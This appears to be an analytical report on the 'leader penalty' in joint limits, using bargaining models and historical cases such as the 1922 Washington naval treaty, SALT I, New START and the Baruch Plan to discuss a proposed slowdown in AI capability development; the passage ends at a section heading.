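# The leader penalty in coordinated slowdowns: how joint limits on fishing, oil, arms and AI treat the front-runner

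## What a joint limit costs the front-runner

Rivals sometimes agree to do less of something that each would rather do more of. Fishing nations cap their catch so that a stock can recover, oil producers hold back barrels to support the price, and nuclear powers have limited their missiles and stopped their tests. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount a similar proposal for AI in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon backed the idea.

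A joint limit rarely burdens all participants equally. The one furthest ahead often has the most to give up, and so the strongest reason to stay out or to leave later. Economists and political scientists have studied parts of this problem under several headings, but there is no settled name for the extra burden on the leader compared with the other participants. This report calls it the "leader penalty".

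### Kinds of limit, kinds of leader

A moratorium stops an activity for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A freeze keeps everyone at the present level. A ceiling sets a maximum, which may be the same for all or different for each participant, as in the naval treaties between the world wars. A proportional cut requires every participant to reduce by the same percentage from a reference figure, called a baseline. Participants often dispute the baseline, because one that expanded just before the reference year gets a larger allowance than one that expanded just after it. These categories overlap in practice. For example, a moratorium on building warships amounts to a freeze on the number of warships.

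Who the leader is depends on what the agreement limits. In arms control it is the state with the best arsenal. Among oil producers it is the one with the most spare capacity, meaning output it is holding back but could quickly add. This may not be the biggest exporter, since a country already pumping all it can loses little from a quota near its current output. In a fishery the leader is the most productive fleet, and in AI it is the company or country with the strongest models. A follower is a participant behind the leader that could catch up. A state can lead in missile accuracy but trail in missile numbers, so when negotiators choose what to count, they also partly decide which side gives up more.

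### Why rivals fail to agree at all

The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rivals each choose whether to limit themselves or race. If both limit themselves, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Inside a country, the two could sign a contract and rely on the courts to enforce it. There are no such courts between states, so states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, as Oye (1985) argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Repeated dealings help somewhat, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later.

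The two players in that game are identical, though, and neither is ahead. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that the model also leaves out the bargaining that comes before enforcement. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty on arms, trade or pollution, and the states involved disagree about which is best. Each may hold out for the version it prefers while guessing at the least the other would accept. Fearon's model links this bargaining to the later enforcement. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of retaliation makes a treaty easier to enforce. But favorable terms are then worth more too, because they will last, so each side has reason to hold out longer. When a leader turns down a limit, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is rejecting the whole idea or only the proposed terms.

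### Three ways to lose

A limit can cost the leader output, position and the use of what it has already built.

Forgone output is what the limit stops the leader from producing, such as fish, oil or AI models. This loss can be smaller than it looks. An oil producer still owns the barrels it holds back, and if the cut raises the price, it earns more on each barrel it sells. A government that does not build a missile saves the money it would have spent on it.

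A front-runner loses relative position when its lead shrinks, which matters wherever a lead brings something that absolute holdings do not. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states that arm partly to deter attack or take territory, and partly because arms influence how they settle other disputes between them. In this model, a state that gives up its edge in weapons by treaty loses bargaining power even if war never comes. Relative position also matters to companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing developers, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

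Idle investment is capacity that the leader has paid for but may not use, such as a trawler kept in port or a data center with nothing it is allowed to run. Adding the wasted equipment to the value of the output it would have made counts the same loss twice. Comparing what each side saves by stopping avoids this. Suppose a unit of output sells for 1, and the capacity to make it costs 0.6 to build and 0.1 to run. A follower that has not built yet saves both costs, so it loses 0.3 on each unit it gives up. A leader that has already built saves only the running cost, so it loses 0.9, three times as much. The United Arab Emirates long complained about its oil quota on these grounds, after spending heavily on new capacity.

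The leader penalty is different from free riding and compliance cost, two other problems with joint limits. Free riding means enjoying the benefit of an agreement without contributing to it, by cheating or by never joining, and followers can do it as easily as leaders. Compliance cost is the expense of carrying out the agreement, such as inspectors, paperwork and dismantling equipment, and it may fall most heavily on small participants with few officials to spare. The leader penalty is how much more the leader would lose than the others even if everyone complied perfectly and inspection were free.

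### A worked example

In this example, a leader has 100 units of whatever the agreement limits and adds 20 a year, while a follower has 60 and adds 10. Without an agreement, they have 120 and 70 units after a year, and the gap between them grows from 40 to 50. The table compares that outcome with three agreements covering the same year. Each side's losses include the units it scraps and the growth it forgoes.

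| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap | Leader's loss | Follower's loss | Leader's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 120 | 70 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Freeze | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% cut for both | 80 | 48 | 32 | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| Equal ceiling of 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Nobody scraps anything under the freeze, but the leader still loses twice as much as the follower. The follower's negotiators can fairly point out that the gap is still 40. The leader's negotiators will reply that it would have been 50. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether to compare the freeze with today's positions or with the positions that the race would have produced.

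The 20% cut looks the most even-handed, and it is when measured by ratio, since the leader still has 1.67 times as much as the follower, as it did at the start. But its surplus over the follower falls to 32 units. The leader has lost little if safety or profit depends on the ratio, but if it depends on the surplus, the leader has lost more than a third of the lead it would otherwise have had. Under the equal ceiling, the leader scraps 40 units while the follower scraps none, and the lead disappears.

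Small changes to the set-up reverse these results. If the follower adds 20 a year and the leader adds 10, the gap shrinks from 40 to 30 within a year without a deal, while a freeze holds it at 40. The follower gives up 20 units and the leader only 10, so the follower has more reason to complain. A front-runner that expects its rivals to overtake it should want a freeze.

With the original growth rates and an equal ceiling of 100 instead of 60, the leader scraps nothing, but it cannot grow during the four years the follower takes to reach 100 at 10 a year. Over those years the leader forgoes 80 units of growth, while the follower forgoes none.

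Who loses from a joint limit, and how much, depends at least as much on the rule and the growth rates as on who is ahead, and all of that is open to bargaining.

### When a payment can fix it

A lopsided deal may still be worth having if the side that gains more compensates the other with a side payment of money, goods or rights. For example, in 2008 the World Trade Organization's dispute body ruled that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules and harmed Brazilian exporters. The United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year for the right to keep the subsidies.

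*Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, uses the cotton case to illustrate a general result. In their model, one state proposes how large a concession to make to another. A concession of size x is worth v(x) to the state that receives it and reduces the proposer's payoff by c(x). If payments are impossible, the proposer concedes just enough to match what the other state would get with no deal, regardless of their joint gain. If payments are possible, the proposer increases the concession until it would lose as much from a further increase as the other state would gain. It then collects a payment equal to v(x) minus the other state's no-deal payoff. The resulting policy has the largest joint gain, and relative power affects only who pays whom and how much.

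That model has each state care about its own payoff alone. A front-runner may also mind what its rival gets, and then it matters how much. Suppose that a deal brings the leader a gain of G<sub>L</sub> and the follower a gain of G<sub>F</sub>, both compared with having no deal. Each side values the deal at its own gain minus k times the rival's gain. With k at 0 a side cares only about itself, and with k at 1 it cares only about the difference between the two. If the follower pays the leader an amount p, the valuations are:

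- Leader: (G<sub>L</sub> + p) − k(G<sub>F</sub> − p)
- Follower: (G<sub>F</sub> − p) − k(G<sub>L</sub> + p)

The payment raises the leader's valuation by (1 + k)p and lowers the follower's by the same amount, so p cancels when the two lines are added, leaving (1 − k)(G<sub>L</sub> + G<sub>F</sub>). If the total gain is positive and k is below 1, this sum is positive, and some payment leaves both sides better off. At k = 1 the sum is zero, so each side dislikes anything the other likes, and to the same degree.

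The equal ceiling of 60 is an example. If the agreement averts a shared danger, and averting it is worth 50 units to each side, the leader gains 50 − 60 = −10 and the follower gains 50 − 10 = 40, a total of 30. With k at 0.5, the leader values the deal at −30 and refuses, while the follower values it at 45. Any payment between 20 and 30 from the follower to the leader gets both to sign, and at 25 each values the deal at 7.5. At k = 0.9, the workable range narrows to between about 24.2 and 25.8. At k = 1, only a payment of exactly 25 works, and it leaves both sides indifferent. The freeze averts the same danger and brings gains of 30 to the leader and 40 to the follower. At k = 0.5, they value those gains at 10 and 25, so no payment is necessary.

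If the two sides have different values of k, a workable payment exists as long as the product of those values is below 1. A leader with a k of 1.5 minds the follower's gains more than it enjoys its own, but it can still reach a deal with a follower whose k is 0.5, because the follower mostly wants the danger gone and will pay for that.

### The quarrel over relative gains

Scholars of international relations long disputed how large k is. Realists hold that states, having no government above them, must watch their relative power because a partner may later become an enemy. In 1988 the realist Joseph Grieco concluded that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or cut back its commitment if its partners gain more, even when its own gains are large. In his formula, a state's utility is its own payoff minus k times the gap between its partner's payoff and its own.

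Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a state that expects to gain 25 from cooperating and expects its partner to gain 60. With a coefficient of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5. Because the result is just above zero, the state joins, even though the formula was meant to express the conclusion that a gap in the partner's favor is reason enough to refuse.

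Grieco's formula is milder still once states can pay each other. Its coefficient, s, multiplies the gap between the two states' gains, whereas k multiplies the rival's whole gain. The two lead to the same decisions when k = s/(1 + s), so a coefficient of 0.7 corresponds to a k of about 0.41, and k approaches 1 only as s grows without limit. By Grieco's own formula, then, two states with a positive total gain could always find a payment that suited both. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if the payment is unavailable or nobody trusts it. Grieco did consider payments, and Kennard and colleagues cite the 1988 article among works that treat them as a way to balance an agreement.

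Lieshout's other objection is that a state may hate its ally gaining far more than it does from an alliance against a common enemy, but will still sign if the alliance saves it from certain destruction. This counts heavily against setting k at 1. Suppose that an agreement spares both sides a disaster, and that escaping it is worth 1,000 to each. At k = 1, each side values the agreement at 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, so it would be indifferent between both sides surviving and both perishing. It is hard to think of a government or company like that. Drissen makes a related point in *A Losing Game*, that competition for position in general has winners and losers but is hardly ever truly zero-sum.

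Fudenberg and Koh build both ideas into their model. A firm's profit rises with its own capability, with weight α, and falls with its rival's, with weight β. Since α is larger than β, equal advances leave both firms richer, and the ratio β/α corresponds roughly to a k below 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both firms' profits for good. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Instead, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up, while the follower goes at full speed. Only the leader holds back, and it does so without compensation because it too would lose everything in a disaster. The result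 depends on the demanding assumption that firms judge the danger correctly, but it shows that being ahead is not in itself a reason to refuse to slow down.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less so among more than two. Suppose k is 1 and two states are offered a deal that brings one of them 10 and the other 12. If there are no other states, the one with 10 falls behind by 2 and refuses. Now suppose a third state stays outside the deal and gains nothing, and each state compares itself with the average of the other two. The average gain of its rivals is now 6, so the state with 10 comes out 4 ahead. This is somewhat encouraging for fishing nations and oil producers, because there are many of them, but it offers very little encouragement for two superpowers.

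In a 1991 model, Robert Powell attributed states' concern for relative gains to their circumstances rather than their preferences. States in the model want absolute gains, but a rival's gain matters to them when the rival could use it to attack, and matters little when starting a war would do the attacker more harm than good. If so, k depends on what a lead can be used for and is not a fixed trait of governments, so it could be high for missiles and close to zero for cod.

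Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated relative gains in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains fades as the number of states grows, even without the disputed assumptions. Powell defended trying out different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

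Miller (2024) later argued, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, that the whole framing was unhelpful. The paper's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after 1962. The goodwill that followed may have benefited both countries, but India still got less of the disputed land than it wanted, and China kept what it had. When two parties divide something, a larger share for one always means a smaller share for the other, whatever they feel about each other. That fits the worked example, where the leader's extra loss under the ceiling was 50 before k was taken into account.

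### The argument that the leader will refuse

The case for expecting the front-runner to reject a joint limit, or to sign and later leave, rests on four premises:

1. The limit takes more from the leader than from the others.
2. The leader values that loss above its share of the joint benefit.
3. The others cannot credibly make up the difference.
4. The leader would discover a breach, or answer it, too late.

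Conclusion: the leader refuses or leaves.

The third premise needs the most support, because payments solved the problem so easily in theory. Kennard and colleagues describe conditions in which payments fail, including secrecy and large shifts in power. A state that does not know how well its opponent would do without a deal makes an offer that some kinds of opponent would accept and others would reject, and in some cases the possibility of payment makes a breakdown more likely. A leader usually knows better than anyone how far ahead it is, and has reason to exaggerate its lead. When power is shifting, a state that expects to be weaker later wants compensation now. In the model, payments can cover a moderate shift, but a larger one exhausts what the rising state can pay, and beyond a certain size no peaceful agreement exists.

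An equal ceiling that lets the follower catch up is a shift of this sort, caused by the treaty itself. Paying the leader in installments does not solve the problem, because the follower can stop paying once it has caught up, and the leader cannot easily regain its lead. Paying everything at the start puts the follower at risk instead, because the leader can take the money and leave the treaty.

Gan (2026) models a pause between two AI powers in *Agreements Have a Clock* and finds that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide new capabilities for a while before release, and a longer delay lets a firm that breaks ranks build a bigger lead before its rival can react.

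If the leader would lose more than it gains from a joint limit and nobody can credibly compensate it, it will refuse even a treaty that every party would fully honor. It may also refuse a treaty whose terms it likes if it could not respond to a breach in time. Negotiators who want the front-runner's signature therefore have to make the deal worthwhile for it, through gentler terms or a payment it can trust, and also give it enough warning of cheating to respond.

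## Ratios and equal ceilings in naval and nuclear arms treaties

The first premise of the case for refusing a joint limit is that it takes more from the leader than from the others. Treaties that limit the number of weapons are a good test of this because their negotiators recorded what each side gave up, sometimes listing ships by name.

### A fixed ratio: the Washington treaty of 1922

Britain ended the First World War with the largest navy, but the United States and Japan were building faster. Congress had approved 16 capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battle cruisers) in 1916. By the autumn of 1921, one was complete and the other 15 were between 4 and 86 percent finished, according to Thomas Buckley's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Completing all 16 would have given the United States the most modern and powerful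 battle fleet in the world. Japan had also planned 16 new capital ships, and Britain had announced that it would match any rival.

On November 12, 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), which prints the speech and proposal, lists what each navy would give up. The United States would scrap 15 old ships and the 15 it was still building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

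The five powers at the conference signed a treaty the following February. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gives the text, which differs only slightly from the proposal. Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, and to preserve the balance the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two. Otherwise none of the three could start a capital ship for ten years, and after that each could replace old ships only up to a ceiling. The ceilings for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each.

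| Capital ships, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to abandon (proposal) | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 |
| Old ships to scrap (proposal) | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 |
| Total given up (proposal) | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Fleet after the treaty's adjustments | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
| Ceiling on replacements | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Treaty ratio | 10 | 10 | 6 |
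| Projected ratio in 1928 with no treaty | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The first premise holds when measured in tons but fails when measured by relative position. The United States offered 45 percent more tonnage than Britain and 88 percent more than Japan, and it gave up more new construction than the two combined. But Buckley estimates (bottom row) that if all three navies had completed their programs, the United States would have been slightly behind Britain and barely ahead of Japan. The treaty gave it equality with Britain and a wide margin over Japan.

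The American program would have put the United States first only if the others had failed to respond, or if Congress had been willing to keep outspending them. Congress was unwilling, voters wanted lower taxes, and President Harding's administration doubted that it could get the money even to finish the ships already under construction. The $330 million already spent could not be recovered. Stopping saved the cost of completing and running the ships, and it also brought limits on two rivals. Some Americans complained in the late 1920s that their government had given up too much without matching cuts by Britain and Japan. Buckley suggests that finishing the fleet first and bargaining around 1926 might have avoided that complaint, but adds that few people in 1921 would have backed building an expensive fleet in order to scrap it.

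The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz suggested that the treaty may have been irrelevant because nobody could afford a race. John Maurer argues against this in the same volume as Buckley. Britain had tried and failed twice in 1919 to get a naval agreement with the United States. During the winter of 1920–21, Prime Minister David Lloyd George's government reluctantly concluded that it would have to build against both rivals if another attempt failed. This is good evidence about Britain, but it doesn't remove the doubts about Congress. Britain may have been preparing to race against ships that the Americans would never have completed.

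Britain's choice fits that of a front-runner that expects to be overtaken. It gave up first place in capital ships, which it had long regarded as essential. But about 70 percent of the tonnage it offered was old, and its own admirals projected that the United States could win an all-out building contest.

### What Japan took instead of ships

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength, and Hughes offered 60 percent. The difference was 52,500 tons on a ceiling of 525,000, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Navy Minister Tomosaburo Kato accepted the lower figure in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan). It excluded Hawaii, Australia and New Zealand, as well as Singapore, which lay west of the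 line of longitude where the freeze ended.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval treaties, an American fleet crossing the Pacific without forward bases would have arrived weaker and had nowhere to resupply. An American critic went further in *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), reprinted by Teaching American History, and dismissed the quarrel over 60 or 70 percent as a deliberate distraction from Japan's real objective. That probably overstates it, given how bitterly Japanese admirals fought over the percentage for the next 14 years. But the freeze was a real side payment, made in rights instead of money. It was also fairly safe for both sides. Dockyards and battleships take years to build, and the treaty required two years' notice to end it, so neither side could take the benefits of the bargain and then quickly break its own commitments.

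American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables, which helped the American negotiators by confirming press reports of what Japan would require to accept 60 percent.

The bargain had strategic merits, but many Japanese officers thought it gave their country a lower rank. Vice Admiral Kanji Kato, who shared a surname with the navy minister, declared that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the ratio. After the minister died in 1923, Vice Admiral Kato led the faction that wanted at least 70 percent.

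The London conference of 1930 set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. An American senator and a Japanese ambassador worked out a compromise that gave Japan 69.75 percent of American tonnage in these smaller warships overall, but just over 60 percent in heavy cruisers, which admirals in both countries cared about most. Because the United States would not finish the last of its own heavy cruisers until 1938, Japan would exceed the heavy cruiser ratio for a few years, with 72.2 percent in 1935, when the next conference was due.

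It did not satisfy Kanji Kato's faction. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that without a deal Japan would face a race it could not win, and got the treaty approved with the emperor's help. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness, and the treaty's opponents gradually pushed its supporters out of the navy's leadership. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the system. In January 1936 its delegates walked out of a second London conference because the United States and Britain refused to accept the same ceiling for all three navies. The treaty limits on Japan ended that December.

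The ratio was one of several causes. By then Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. The economics had changed too. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that governments in the 1920s had expected cuts in arms spending to bring prosperity, but in the 1930s they found that building warships helped to revive their economies. The ratio gave the treaty's Japanese opponents an easily understood grievance that lasted long after the savings had lost their appeal.

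### Cruisers and aircraft carriers

Hughes originally wanted the 5:5:3 ratio to cover smaller warships too. France, offended at its low ranking, accepted its capital-ship quota only on condition that the treaty not cap the smaller ships. Buckley thinks Britain would probably have blocked the cap anyway, because it wanted more cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers.

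A race in cruisers followed. Over the next five years the Royal Navy laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the American and Japanese navies combined. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed largely because Britain insisted on more cruisers than the United States, to protect the sea routes of its empire. Britain had given up its lead in battleships but kept one in cruisers for a while, and the freedom to build cruisers made equality in battleships easier for its admirals to accept.

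The treaty capped aircraft carriers far above what anyone then had, and it let each navy convert two hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) observe in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that the rules pushed navies toward carriers because battleship quotas were nearly full and carrier quotas were nearly empty. The treaty changed the kind of ships navies built as well as the number, and carriers went on to dominate the Pacific war.

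The political scientist Hedley Bull later drew on this history to warn American and Soviet negotiators that limiting only long-range missiles could have similar results.

### An unlimited field for the leader: SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One restricted missile defenses. The other, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), froze launchers for long-range missiles, meaning land silos and submarine tubes, for five years. Neither side could start building new silos after July 1, 1972. Each could add submarine launchers up to a maximum, but only by retiring older launchers.

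| Agreement | What the figures count | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Submarine missile launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Warheads, for which it set no limit | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |
| Vladivostok, 1974 | Long-range missiles and bombers | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Vladivostok, 1974 | Missiles with multiple warheads | 1,320 | 1,320 |
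| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | 700 | 700 |

The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had the better arsenal. Its missiles were more accurate, and it had begun to fit them with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile hit several targets. *SALT II*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes the higher Soviet launcher numbers as compensation for these American advantages. The freeze covered only launchers, so the United States, as the leader, could keep adding warheads. The warhead totals in the table come from a June 1972 letter from White House aide Alexander Haig to Ronald Reagan, cited in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016).

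In the short run the United States gave up almost nothing under the freeze, because it had no program under way to build more missile submarines. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine a year. American briefing notes from that month, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), estimated that without a deal the Soviets could have 80 to 85 modern submarines and more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. The agreement limited them to 62 and 950, so by that comparison the follower gave up more.

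Critics preferred to compare the agreement with the levels at the start of the talks. William Van Cleave testified that its supporters deliberately ignored those levels and measured it against the ones they expected after five years without a deal (republished by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2022). The two sides in the worked example of a freeze disagreed in the same way. Marshall Wright, an official responsible for relations with Congress, warned before the signing that the supporters' comparison would persuade only about 5 percent of Americans, and that the rest would ask why the United States had no building program if it needed one.

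Moscow also had complaints. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, stated that the higher Soviet ceiling only partly made up for the submarines of America's NATO allies and for American missile submarine bases abroad. The Americans rejected this. Each government thought the other had some advantage that the ceilings didn't reflect.

The American lead in MIRVs, which the agreement left unlimited, did not last long. Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had called for a ban on MIRVs in 1969, arguing that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger preferred to keep the lead. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that it would last as long as the agreement did, even if the Soviets developed MIRVs. The Soviets tested their first MIRV in August 1973 and began deploying them in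 1974, then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force.

Kissinger may have been right about the number of warheads. If the Soviets had added 500 a year, they would have gone from 3,700 in 1974 to about 5,200 by 1977, still fewer than the Americans had started with. But the Pentagon was worried about the kind of missile, because Soviet rockets could lift much heavier loads, so each could carry more or larger warheads.

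Suppose two sides each have 100 missiles, all in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 50 silos and has nothing left. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 100 silos by firing 20 missiles and keep the other 80, so both sides have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Limiting launchers doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because it encourages each side to put more warheads on each missile.

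American officials disagreed about how serious the danger was. The Air Force thought it was greatly exaggerated, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a successful surprise attack on the silos would be extremely difficult. Kissinger asked why vulnerable silos should matter if bombers and submarines would survive. But in December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) treats this remark as the closest he came to regret.

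In the spring of 1973, Kissinger favored an option that would have left the United States with 350 land-based MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union with none. Once the Soviet Union had successfully tested its own MIRVs, it had no reason to accept such terms, and it was too late for a ban. The United States had refused to limit its strongest technology while it was comfortably ahead, and the Soviet Union refused while it was catching up, so they could agree only on a ceiling high enough to let both build.

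### Equal ceilings: from the Jackson amendment to New START

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the Soviet Union, rejected the argument that better technology justified a lower launcher limit for the United States. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed it 56 to 35 in September 1972. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) recounts that Jackson asked during the debate what was wrong with parity. He argued for equal numbers of launchers, with an allowance for the weight that missiles could carry, but did not include warheads, where the United States was ahead, in his definition of equality.

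The American objection resembles the Japanese objection to the 5:5:3 ratio. Japan had received a freeze on bases, and the United States had kept its freedom to build MIRVs, but opponents in both countries attacked their own side's lower number. A ratio is easier to explain in a speech than what a government got in exchange for it.

President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a framework with equal totals at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and 1,320 of the missiles could carry MIRVs. American planners had estimated the forces in late 1972 at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union. From those levels, the Soviets would have had to remove about 100, and the Americans could have added 200 if Congress had paid for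 them. The equal ceiling satisfied Jackson's principle while requiring very little sacrifice from either military.

It still allowed a large increase in warheads. Kissinger later argued in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that the real failure was the lack of a tighter agreement in time, since the Soviets went on to exceed the 1,000 MIRVed missiles that Washington had thought intolerable in 1974. That may be true of the later years, but a ban on MIRVs would have been easier to get before either side had deployed them.

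An equal ceiling requires the larger holder to give up much more when the ceiling is far below what that side already has. The extreme case is a ceiling of zero, as in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which lasted until 2019. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States, or more than twice as many.

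Moscow lost less than the count suggests, though. From late 1983 the United States had stationed missiles of this class in Western Europe, where they could hit Soviet territory within minutes. The treaty removed that danger in return for Soviet missiles that threatened America's allies but could not reach the American mainland. Because the limit was zero for both sides, there was also no ratio to resent. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal, which suited the United States because it had the larger navy.

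New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, set equal ceilings for the United States and Russia, including 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia was already below that number when the treaty took effect, so only the United States had to make cuts in that category. The United States could accept this partly because the treaty limited deployed warheads but not stored ones. It could take warheads off its missiles, store them, and put them back if the treaty collapsed. The two countries still competed, mostly in short-range nuclear weapons, where Russia had more, and in missile defenses, where the United States was ahead.

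Hughes's battleships could not be returned to service. The 1922 treaty required their owners to sink them, break them up or, in a few cases, convert them to targets, so a navy that changed its mind would have had to build new ships. A leader therefore risks much less by signing a treaty that lets it store what it gives up.

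## Stopping further progress: the nuclear monopoly and the test moratoria

A cap on weapons requires any country above it to give some up, while a ban on developing better weapons leaves existing ones alone and deprives the leader only of the improvements it would have made. How much the leader loses under a ban depends on what is left to discover and who would discover it first. Governments began arguing about this in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

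### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In mid-1946 the United States had only about half a dozen atomic bombs, according to Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former French atomic energy official. On June 14 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. Once this system was working and no great power could veto its punishments, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how.

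Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and consider how to check compliance only after the ban was in place, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. His plan also kept the Security Council veto.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Survey of uranium and thorium, then international control of plants | Ban on atomic weapons, with existing bombs destroyed within three months |
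| Later steps | Americans give up their bombs | Inspection and control |
| If the process stops halfway | The Americans have their bombs and know what the Soviets have | The Americans have no bombs and cannot check what the Soviets are doing |

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the order of steps in the American plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could withdraw after the survey having given up very little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace had made the same objection at the time, arguing that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspectors might also find targets for American bombers.

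The Soviet order would instead have exposed the United States, which had sent most of its wartime army home and relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet forces in Europe. Under Gromyko's plan, it would have lost that deterrent within months, with no way to find out whether Moscow was building a bomb. It would have kept some of its lead because American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, but they would have needed time to rebuild.

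Smaller steps would have solved only part of the problem. The United States could have given up its bombs one at a time, but once inspectors had mapped the Soviet Union's uranium deposits, the Soviets could not have taken back the information.

Probably no order would have worked. Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On December 31, 1946, the commission approved Baruch's proposals ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept them from going further.

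American officials also overestimated how long their monopoly would last. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But one postwar military plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the vote. A leader that expects its lead to last ten years will demand more in return for giving it up than one that expects it to last three.

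### Why a test halt suited the United States

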